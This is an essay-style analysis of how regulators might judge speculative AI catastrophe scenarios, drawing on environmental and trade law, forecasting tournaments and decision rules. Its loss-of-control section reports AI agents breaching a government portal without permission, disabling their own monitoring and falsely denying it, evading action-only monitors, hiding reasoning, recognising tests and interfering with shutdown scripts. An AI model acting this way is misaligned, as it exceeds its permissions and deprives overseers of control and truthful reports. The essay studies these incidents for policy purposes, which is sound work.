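The Council withdrew all its regulations under the Act in February 2025 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026, in its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). President Trump had revoked the 1977 order that told the Council to issue regulations, and the Council concluded that it had no power to bind other agencies without that order. This reason was unrelated to the merits of the 1986 test.

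The Act still applies. Its text on GovInfo, the government's publishing service, requires agencies to describe the "reasonably foreseeable" effects of what they propose. A 2023 amendment, also on GovInfo, exempts agencies from doing new research unless it is essential to the choice and reasonable in cost and time. Agencies now write their own procedures. The Department of the Interior has rescinded over 80% of its NEPA regulations and moved its policies into a handbook, according to Columbia Law School's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026).

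The Council on Environmental Quality's nonbinding *Agency NEPA Procedures Template* keeps the duty to disclose missing information but has no clause on unlikely catastrophes. It also says agencies should generally leave out effects that are remote in time or result from a lengthy causal chain. This would be a bad rule for AI because most routes to a catastrophe have many steps, and an official who followed it could dismiss a scenario even if there were good evidence for every step.

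American agencies do still analyse improbable disasters. In *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (July 2026, available on FindLaw), a federal appeals court ruled on the Commission's review of severe nuclear accidents, which filled an appendix of more than 100 pages. The Commission estimated that the risk was on average about 120 times lower than a deliberately pessimistic figure from 1996, which it had already considered small. Environmental groups wanted it to give more weight to ageing parts and to the effects of climate change on storms and floods. The judges sided with the Commission, partly because nobody had suggested that either factor could raise the risk enough to cancel out such a large difference.

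They contrasted this with a case that the Commission lost in 2012. It had predicted that pools of spent nuclear fuel would not cause serious leaks, and had relied on past leaks and its own compliance programme instead of analysing future leaks. An AI regulator that followed both rulings could skip a refinement that could not change its conclusion. But when a developer promises that its monitoring will catch a dangerous system, the regulator would still have to study what happens if the monitoring fails.

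### European law on hypothetical risks

European judges faced the same problem in a case about animal feed. Farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. In 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, banned several of these antibiotics, including virginiamycin. Pfizer, the drug's only producer in the world, sued.

The fear was that antibiotics in feed would favour resistant bacteria in animals, that the resistance would spread to bacteria in people, and that related medicines would then stop working. According to Times Higher Education, when the ban was adopted nobody had proved that using these antibiotics led to resistance in humans. But the World Health Organization and other specialist bodies had recommended in 1997 and 1998 that farmers stop using them in feed, at once or gradually.

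In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance held that governments do not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real or that its effects would be serious. However, they cannot act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", founded on conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified (quoted in the case note *Precautionary Principle*). The court upheld the ban and rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to the United Nations' environment programme (UNEP 2002).

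The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had not supported the ban. The court let the governments depart from the committee's advice because they had given reasons of comparable scientific quality. The same principle would be useful for AI, where expert panels disagree. An official could overrule a panel that dismissed a scenario, but would have to counter its evidence with evidence of comparable scientific quality.

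### Trade law and "theoretical uncertainty"

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a similar test because governments sometimes use food safety as an excuse to keep out foreign goods. Its rules generally require governments to base food safety measures on an assessment of the risk. The United States and Canada used these rules to challenge a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones.

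The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, ruled in *EC – Hormones* (1998) that a government could not rely on "theoretical uncertainty" as a risk. The Body meant the doubt that always remains because science can never prove that a substance will never harm anyone. That doubt applies to any substance, including tap water.

The Appellate Body was lenient in other respects. It did not require a government to quantify the risk or show that it exceeded a minimum size. A government could rely on a minority of scientists if they were qualified and respected, and could consider how people behave in real life as well as laboratory results.

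Europe still lost, because its studies showed that these hormones could cause cancer in general but did not deal with the residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert estimated that such meat would give breast cancer to about one woman in a million. The Appellate Body gave this estimate little weight because the expert had not based it on studies of those residues. In a later round of the dispute in 2008, the Appellate Body added that a minority view must still have the rigour of reputable science.

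The European and WTO cases were about whether a government could ban something, whereas the American rule was about what an agency had to study. A ban is a much heavier burden on the people it affects than a study is. A regulator choosing which AI scenarios to examine should therefore accept weaker evidence than the judges in Pfizer or the Appellate Body would want for a ban.

### A checklist for AI scenarios

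The cases suggest four questions to ask about any scenario:

1. **What is the causal path?** Whoever proposes the scenario should write out each step from the present to the harm. Europe lost the hormones case because it had evidence about hormones and cancer but had skipped the step involving meat.
2. **What is the evidence for each link?** It may be an observation, an experiment or a close precedent, but it has to concern that link.
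3. **Would qualified people accept the method?** They need not agree with the conclusion.
4. **What finding would count against the scenario?** If no finding could, the worry is a theoretical uncertainty.

It makes sense for a regulator to study a speculative scenario when most of its steps have support and researchers could test the one that doesn't. Requiring support for every step would rule out all speculative scenarios, since each has at least one unsupported step. When the essential steps all rest on supposition, the regulator can set the scenario aside and write down what evidence would justify reopening it.

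The regulator should look for missing evidence before it dismisses a scenario, as American agencies had to under both the 1978 and 1986 rules. This matters more for AI than it did in the deer case, because AI developers keep much of the relevant information private. If the regulator treated their silence as a lack of evidence, they would benefit from withholding information.

### An AI-enabled attack on infrastructure

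In one scenario, criminals or a hostile state use AI to shut down a country's electricity supply. They use AI to find a software flaw and turn it into a working attack. They get from an office network into the machines that control the grid and cut the power. The outage spreads so far and lasts so long that many people die.

The opening steps have good support. Bengio and colleagues found that attackers already use AI to find software flaws. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state used its model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, a few of which they broke into. The campaign did not involve sabotage, but it shows that AI can carry out much of an intrusion against real targets.

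Attackers took the later steps years ago without help from modern AI. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand.

No publicly known cyberattack has blacked out a large region for weeks, so the scenario's weakest step, from a serious outage to a catastrophe, is still speculative. But that step is easy to investigate, because engineers have models of how failures spread through a grid and security teams can practise attacks on replicas of control systems. If operators could keep a grid running by hand throughout a long attack on many sites, that would be strong evidence against the catastrophic version.

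The scenario deserves study. It depends most on how quickly people could repair a grid, and most of the missing evidence is about that, so a regulator that consulted only AI experts would learn little about it.

### Loss of control over AI agents

Loss of control is a harder case, because in 2023 most of the path to it was conjecture. Critics could fairly have compared it with the herbicide analyses, in which the agencies had to start by assuming the harm. The table breaks the path into six links and compares the evidence for each at the end of 2023 and in December 2026.

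| Link | End of 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent does things its operators did not intend | Observed in games and simulations | Observed in real use |
| It enters outside systems without permission | Conjecture | Observed in real use |
| It weakens or evades monitoring | Conjecture | Observed in real use and in tests |
| It misleads people about what it has done | Observed in staged tests | Observed in real use |
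| It resists being shut down | Conjecture | Observed in staged tests |
| People cannot regain control, and the harm is catastrophic | Conjecture | Conjecture |

Some early evidence existed in 2023. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-4, in a staged test, had told a worker it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But few people then used AI agents for serious work, so there was little evidence from real use.

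By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

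A few days later, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published related findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. The institute found that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When it told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments for running software safely), recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

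There is less evidence that AI models resist being shut down. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in 2025 that some models in staged tests interfered with a script meant to shut them down.

This evidence doesn't show how often these events happen. OpenAI chose which 19 cases to publish, and nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks its agents completed in the same months. The institute had instructed its models to escape, so its experiment measured their ability to do so, not their inclination. But to decide what to study, a regulator needs to know only whether the links can occur, and four of the six have now occurred outside a laboratory.

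### The case for engineering failures

Many people see the same incidents as ordinary engineering failures, a view that appears in the Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times. In this view, developers gave persistent software a goal, too much access and loosely worded instructions, and it kept going when a sensible employee would have stopped to ask. OpenAI said the weakened monitoring might be "benign" over-persistence, but also admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

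This reading is plausible, and it fits the Medicare breach better than any story about a machine seeking power. But it doesn't remove any steps from the path to loss of control. That scenario needs an agent to escape oversight, and an agent can do that without wanting to. If a prisoner walks out because a guard left the gate open, the prison still has to work out what would happen if a more dangerous prisoner did the same.

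The cause matters more for the links that nobody has observed in real use. If loose permissions and weak sandboxes explain the incidents, the incidents should become rare as developers tighten security, even while models improve. The engineering explanation would be harder to defend if incidents continued in well-secured systems, or if agents began to conceal things without any instruction that could explain it. Because evidence could count against the loss of control scenario, it meets the last condition on the checklist.

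Tests alone may not be enough to decide, since models can often recognise them. The UK institute found that a pre-release Anthropic model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Regulators will also need records of incidents in real use, including those that developers would rather not publish. Australia waited three months to hear about its own portal, which suggests that regulators cannot rely on voluntary disclosure.

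### RAND's test of extinction scenarios

Extinction is the most extreme version of the final link. Michael Vermeer, who compared extinction forecasts to prophecies, and his colleagues at RAND tested that link in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet.

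They granted the "if" that Nordmann wants questioned, a highly capable AI that sets out to kill everyone, and examined the "then", which is whether a given weapon could do it. They concluded that nuclear war could not, because there are too few warheads.

Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, many in remote places, so an AI would also have to find and kill the survivors. The researchers thought this extremely difficult but could not rule it out. They also could not rule out an AI deliberately heating the planet, since some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

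"We could not rule it out" is weak support on its own, and it comes close to the theoretical uncertainty that the Appellate Body rejected. The study's list of what an AI would need to cause extinction is more useful. The AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and keep itself running with no humans left to maintain it. Researchers can look for evidence of each. By late 2026 they had some evidence of deception and of evading monitors, but none of a system that could maintain itself without people.

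Under the checklist, nuclear war fails as a route to extinction but easily qualifies for study as a catastrophe. An engineered pandemic also qualifies, because natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people and biologists understand how diseases spread, though the step from there to extinction is speculative. The physics of deliberate heating is sound, but someone would have to make enormous quantities of gas without being stopped, and there is no evidence that an AI could arrange this. A regulator could reasonably set that scenario aside for now and reopen it if AI systems began to run chemical plants without human supervision.

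## Deciding how far to trust probability estimates

Careful forecasters' estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction range from practically zero to more than a third. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore all such estimates. Most of their argument is sound, but it does not show that the risk is small, and some estimates are still good enough for some purposes.

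### Why asteroids are easier

No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but scientists can estimate how often to expect one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy increases, so they can extend the pattern to larger, unseen ones. They use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide.

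Even a large data set would not be enough without the physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal demonstrates this with terrorism. Researchers had compiled records of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a regular pattern. If that pattern continued up to the size of the whole human population, the chance of a terrorist attack causing extinction in the next 50 years would be 3 in a billion. But titotal warns against taking this figure seriously. The pattern holds for attacks up to a few thousand deaths, and a very slight bend beyond that point would make the estimate at least 1,000 times smaller. The pattern also shifted considerably during the 50 years because terrorists, unlike asteroids, change their methods.

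There is no past pattern to extend when estimating the risk of extinction by AI. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The estimate also depends largely on which class is chosen, as two examples from Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* show. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But on about a dozen occasions a more intelligent species of human or near-human arose and wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%.

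Theory does not help much either. Some researchers have estimated the computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming it must do as many calculations as a brain. That assumption is far less certain than the physics of impacts, and even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises another difficulty for policy. An analyst can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact as if nobody will try to prevent it, then estimate how much a deflection programme would help. AI risk has no such baseline, because AI exists only through human activity, and developers already work on making their systems controllable so that they can sell them. An estimate of the probability of extinction from AI therefore includes a guess about how well people will respond to the danger.

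### The 2022 tournament

Without data or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. The most thorough attempt to collect such judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants were 89 experts on dangers such as AI and pandemics and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for good arguments.

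Nobody can reward a correct forecast of extinction, so for questions about the years after 2030 the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted one another's forecasts and scored higher the closer they came. In theory, people who work hard to find the truth will arrive at forecasts similar to those of others who do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this works only if there is evidence to find. They also expect future participants to start from the medians the organisers have now published.

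The table gives the estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The organisers defined extinction as any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it near zero. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates across both groups ran from about one in a million to 37%.

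Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because with distant events they ran little risk of being embarrassed by the results. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

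The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been especially interested in existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a similar bias among AI researchers in general, since people often enter the field because they believe AI will change the world.

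The wording of the question may matter even more than who answers it. The institute separately surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction by AI was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median answer, which titotal quotes, was 1 in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower, although the new wording contained no information about AI. One of the institute's employees thought that tournament participants were probably less suggestible because they had considered the subject before. That seems right, but the experts' median was only eight times the superforecasters', so even a small fraction of this effect could be larger than the difference between the two groups.

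### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that officials can't decide whose estimates to trust by looking at who has been right before, because an ordinary track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Their argument depends on how forecasts are scored.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who forecasts an 80% chance of rain scores ln(0.8), or −0.22, if it rains and ln(0.2), or −1.61, if it stays dry. Scores nearer zero are better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The same forecast scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, and lower is better.

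Now imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they consider. F always reports it. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so a one-in-a-million event also gets 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is clearly the better forecaster, but it takes an enormous number of forecasts to be 95% sure that F will have the better score:

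1. Call G's minimum ε, which here is 0.01. G makes errors only on events with a true probability below ε, and these are a fraction ε of all events.
2. On those events, F's average advantage is about ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score.
3. Averaged over all events, the advantage shrinks to about ε², or 0.0001, under the logarithmic score and ε³, or 0.000001, under the Brier score.
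4. Luck makes scores vary from event to event, with a variance of about 0.1. After N forecasts each, luck typically moves the difference between the two averages by about √(0.1/N).
5. F's advantage becomes visible only once luck moves the averages by less than that advantage. Ignoring constants, this takes 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score, or 100 million, and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, or a trillion.

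These totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so either might get an easier set. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical on the 99% where they agree, and most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 forecasts are then enough under either score. Roughly 1,000 of those would be about events with a true probability below 1%. G's forecasts imply that ten of these events will happen, but on average only five will. An organiser who asked only about such unlikely events could therefore detect G's overestimates with about 1,000 questions.

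A well-designed test could reveal who exaggerates small risks. But to check forecasts of extinction by AI, the organiser would need about a thousand unlikely events that call for the same skill, and nobody knows what those would be. A forecaster might judge dam failures well and still be unable to judge the risks of superintelligence. This lack of a reference class, or set of comparable events, is a more serious obstacle than the scoring rules.

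Narayanan and Kapoor also think the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, since a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. If a forecaster thinks the true chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 10% or one in a million, the best answer under this score is the average, about 5%. But 5% is also the correct figure for calculating expected losses, so the forecaster has not exaggerated. A bare "5%" doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is, so an official should ask for the range as well.

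### Later forecasting exercises

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all shorter-term ones that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Over all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters generally did no better than simply predicting no change. The participants with the best short-term records were about as worried about extinction as the rest.

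In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who insisted on using these estimates to prefer those of superforecasters. That advice looks weaker now, because the superforecasters did worse on AI. Their low estimate also depended partly on expecting slow progress. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The forecasts closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so both medians are now mainly of historical interest.

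The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another project, which asked people who disagreed strongly to find out why. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their minds the most. The researchers expect one of the best of these questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point, so an official who waits for the experts to agree will probably wait beyond 2030. The groups were much closer on whether AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, at 40% and 30%. This question covered more than extinction, but much of the dispute seems to be about how soon a disaster might come.

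The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's early results, in the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, show that experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about the speed. In the ninth round, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked the panel about AI killing more than 10% of the world's population, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government would restrict the release of a model. The last two questions are more useful for judging forecasters, since everyone can eventually see who was right.

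### The case for using numbers anyway

Professional forecasters reply that everyone relies on probabilities, whether or not they write them down. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, and people interpret such words very differently. A number is easier to dispute, but it can still mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan bewildered experts when, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

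Forecasts can also show a danger growing. In the winter of 2021–22, news outlets disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the community's estimate rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. This is impressive, but the forecasters could study many past invasions and learned within weeks whether they were right, while people forecasting human extinction can do neither.

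A more modest use of probability estimates is to find out what would change the minds of people who disagree. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction by AI at 10% and another at one in a million. Both might say that an AI-enabled attack that shut down the American power grid for a day would raise their estimate, the first to 10.2% and the second to one in a thousand. The estimates may be unreliable, but the answers show which events the second person considers important and does not expect.

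### An unknown risk is not a small one

Alexander calls it the "safe uncertainty fallacy" to treat a risk as small because nobody can estimate it. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that society should go ahead. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. There would be no past cases or theory to go on, but nobody would conclude that the ship must be harmless.

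The starship example is a good answer to anyone who argues that we are safe because we don't know what will happen. But ignorance alone does not justify any probability, high or low. Alexander says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. This rule fails for the starship, which might destroy humanity, befriend it or ignore it, because these three outcomes cannot each have a 50% chance.

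Some people make the opposite mistake and assume that an unknown risk must be fairly large. titotal imagines a man who knows little about volcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument avoids the safe uncertainty fallacy because it is about how far the estimates can be trusted. They come closer to the fallacy when they discuss bias. They give several reasons the estimates might be too high but set aside the reasons they might be too low, because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. This approach can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

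They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. Another reader of their essay fairly asked whether policies should also have to help if the risk is high. A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk* similarly argues that radical uncertainty about AI's safety should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

### Whether everyone has to accept the number

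Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is about legitimacy. A government that forbids a company to publish its models owes the company an explanation, and a forecaster's hunch is not one. That seems right, but they also require a restriction to rest on a belief that reasonable people could not reject, and hardly any probability estimate would meet that stricter standard.

In the Pfizer and hormones rulings, courts let governments rely on contested science if it was of good quality. Opponents could examine and dispute the governments' reasons, even if they never accepted the conclusion.

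The standard would also rule out doing nothing. If a government allows the release of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, it exposes the public to danger because it believes the danger is small, and reasonable people can reject that belief too.

Narayanan and Kapoor relax the standard for less drastic measures, such as preparing for economic disruption. It would make sense to generalize this, so that a government needs better reasons the more it takes away from people. A median expert estimate of 3% would then not justify much, because nobody can check what it is based on. A test in which a model gave a novice working instructions for a weapon would justify far more.

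### Separating storytellers from underwriters

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to produce estimates that people can check more easily. The method is based on an exercise from a US government terrorism insurance programme. The programme asked insurers to imagine that at 11:00 a.m. on September 19, 2023, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta and spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. Nothing like this had ever happened, but the insurers had to estimate what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical care.

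*Dark Speculation* would turn this into a regular process for AI, with six steps:

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the story is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters revise their estimates for any real events that occur.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a total.
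5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
6. It writes another story and starts again.

The agency calculates the total expected yearly loss by multiplying each scenario's yearly frequency by its average loss and adding up the results. Suppose underwriters give a certain attack on the power grid a 1-in-500 chance each year and expect it to cost $100 billion. That scenario adds $200 million a year to the total, whereas an analyst who counted only past events would add nothing for an attack that had never happened.

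Separating the people who write the stories from the underwriters who judge how likely they are is meant to restrain exaggeration. People who spend weeks on a vivid story may come to believe it, while the underwriters have less reason to defend it and can say that it would almost never happen. A detailed story also helps people find the points where someone could intervene. In one of the paper's stories, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. An official who reads it might decide to monitor requests for such chemicals or watch the laboratories that could make them.

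The weakness is in the probabilities. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly estimated losses, which they could do because they knew what they had insured, and they did not have to estimate how often such bombs would go off. For AI they would have to estimate both, and the paper acknowledges that estimates of an imagined catastrophe can't be checked against real events. Its mathematics assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero. Its argument about restraining exaggeration also assumes that underwriters judge the frequency of a disaster more accurately the bigger it is. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that everyone might be wrong in the same direction, and separate teams would not prevent this if both had read the same alarming forecasts.

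The method would probably work best for large but limited disasters, such as a long power cut, where engineers and insurers know a lot about the damage. For extinction, the underwriters would have no more evidence than the superforecasters had.

### Uses an estimate can bear

A rough estimate is good enough when every plausible value leads to the same decision. Paying a few people to study loss of control makes sense whether the chance of extinction is 3% or 0.38%. The tournament's participants seem to have agreed, since both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

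Forecasts are also useful for questions that will be settled within a few years, because people can then check who was right, but the questions need careful wording. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but found it almost useless for policy, because the question defined intelligence by results in graduate exams. A regulator would learn more by asking about something it would act on, such as how many times AI agents will break into outside systems next year.

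A regulator can also learn from changes in an estimate if the same people answer the same question each time. If a panel's median rises from 2% to 6% in a year, the regulator should find out what led panelists to raise their estimates, even if it trusts neither figure.

No current estimate of the probability of extinction by AI is reliable enough to multiply by the world's population. The college graduates' median estimate was 2% with one wording of the survey question and 1 in 30 million with another, which would imply 160 million expected deaths or about 270. A government that based its policy on this calculation would in effect be basing it on how the question was worded.

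An overall estimate of risk can't show whether a particular rule would help. If the chance of extinction is 3%, a licensing scheme might lower it to 2%, or might raise it to 4% by driving development to a less careful country. To choose between rules, an official needs evidence about the steps toward extinction that each rule would change.

Low estimates are no more reliable than high ones. The superforecasters who answered "close to zero" had no reference class or tested theory either. A developer that cites their 0.38% to avoid safety testing therefore has no better evidence than a campaigner who cites the experts' 12% to demand a ban.

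## Choosing a decision rule for severe or irreversible harm

An official who has a credible scenario but only an unreliable estimate of its probability still has to decide what to do. A decision rule is a method for making that choice based on what the official knows. Most arguments about AI policy rely on one of four rules: expected value, maximin, minimax regret or option value. Officials with the same facts can choose opposite policies if they use different rules.

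Each rule compares actions, such as permitting or banning a product, across possible states of the world, such as the product being safe or dangerous. Let v(a, s) be the value of action a in state s, and p(s) be the probability of that state.

### Expected value and the break-even point

Officials who do ordinary cost-benefit analysis use expected value. For each action a, they multiply the value of its result in each possible state s by the probability of that state, add up the products p(s) × v(a, s), and choose the action with the highest total. To do this they need a probability for every state and a value for every result, with all the values in the same unit, usually money.

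A hypothetical safety rule would cost $2 billion and halve the chance of an AI disaster that would cost $1,000 billion. If the chance of the disaster without the rule is p, the rule reduces the expected loss by p × $500 billion, which exceeds the rule's cost when p is above 0.4%.

Suppose that experts' estimates of p range from 0.01% to 5%. At 0.01%, the rule costs $2 billion and prevents an expected loss of only $50 million. At 5%, it prevents an expected loss of $25 billion for the same cost. When estimates are this far apart, their average depends mostly on which experts the official happened to ask.

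Knowing the break-even point still helps. The official only needs to find out whether the chance is above 0.4%, not whether it is 1% or 5%, because the rule is worth its cost at both. People who disagree about the rule can check whether they disagree on that question or on another, such as whether the rule would really halve the chance. The break-even point also shows how much cheaper the rule would have to be to justify it at lower estimates. If engineers could provide the same protection for $40 million, the rule would be worth its cost at every estimate in the range.

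Cass Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when officials can estimate a range for the costs and benefits they are unsure of. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall, but even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost. The method fails when the range is too wide. If a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more, officials can't tell whether the benefits will exceed the break-even point. Extinction by AI looks much more like this second case.

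### Pascal's wager and unbounded losses

A break-even point also depends on the size of the loss, and people disagree widely about how to value human extinction. Pascal's wager is the extreme case because its stake, eternal happiness, is treated as infinite. An infinite gain multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so believing in God has the higher expected value however unlikely it is that God exists.

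A finite but very large loss has nearly the same effect. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) cites the judge Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" that extinction would cost $600 trillion. At that figure, the $2 billion rule in the example breaks even at a probability of 1 in 150,000. If the loss is a thousand times larger, the rule breaks even at 1 in 150 million. As the loss grows, the break-even probability falls towards zero, and any rule that might help at all will pass.

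Engineers usually assess a hazard by combining its probability with its severity, but this is hard to do for existential risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), points out that if there were even a negligible chance of an AI model causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite.

A standard objection to Pascal's wager is that some other god might punish believers. Belief could then bring infinite gain or infinite loss, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. Similarly, a ban on AI might prevent AI from causing extinction, but it might also stop people from building a system that would have prevented extinction by an engineered plague. An official who treats extinction as infinitely bad would then face an infinite expected loss with or without the ban.

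The expected loss can be infinite even if every possible outcome is finite. Phillips-Robins explains this with climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's estimates implied about a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than five degrees. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, there is little chance of more than about six degrees. If they have a "fat tail", meaning that extreme results are much more common than on a bell curve, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1%. Nobody knows which is right. The economist Martin Weitzman proved in his "dismal theorem" that, under certain assumptions about uncertainty and people's aversion to losses, a sufficiently fat tail makes the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should give up almost all its income to avoid the possibility of catastrophe. An analyst can prevent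 this by capping the loss, but the answer will depend heavily on the cap.

Phillips-Robins shows why a rule of ignoring tiny probabilities is hard to defend. A policy with a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is clearly better than one that is certain to save a single life. Lowering the chance very slightly and multiplying the number of lives many times over gives a policy that looks better again. After enough such steps the chance of success is minute, and anyone who rejects the final policy has to say which step was the mistake.

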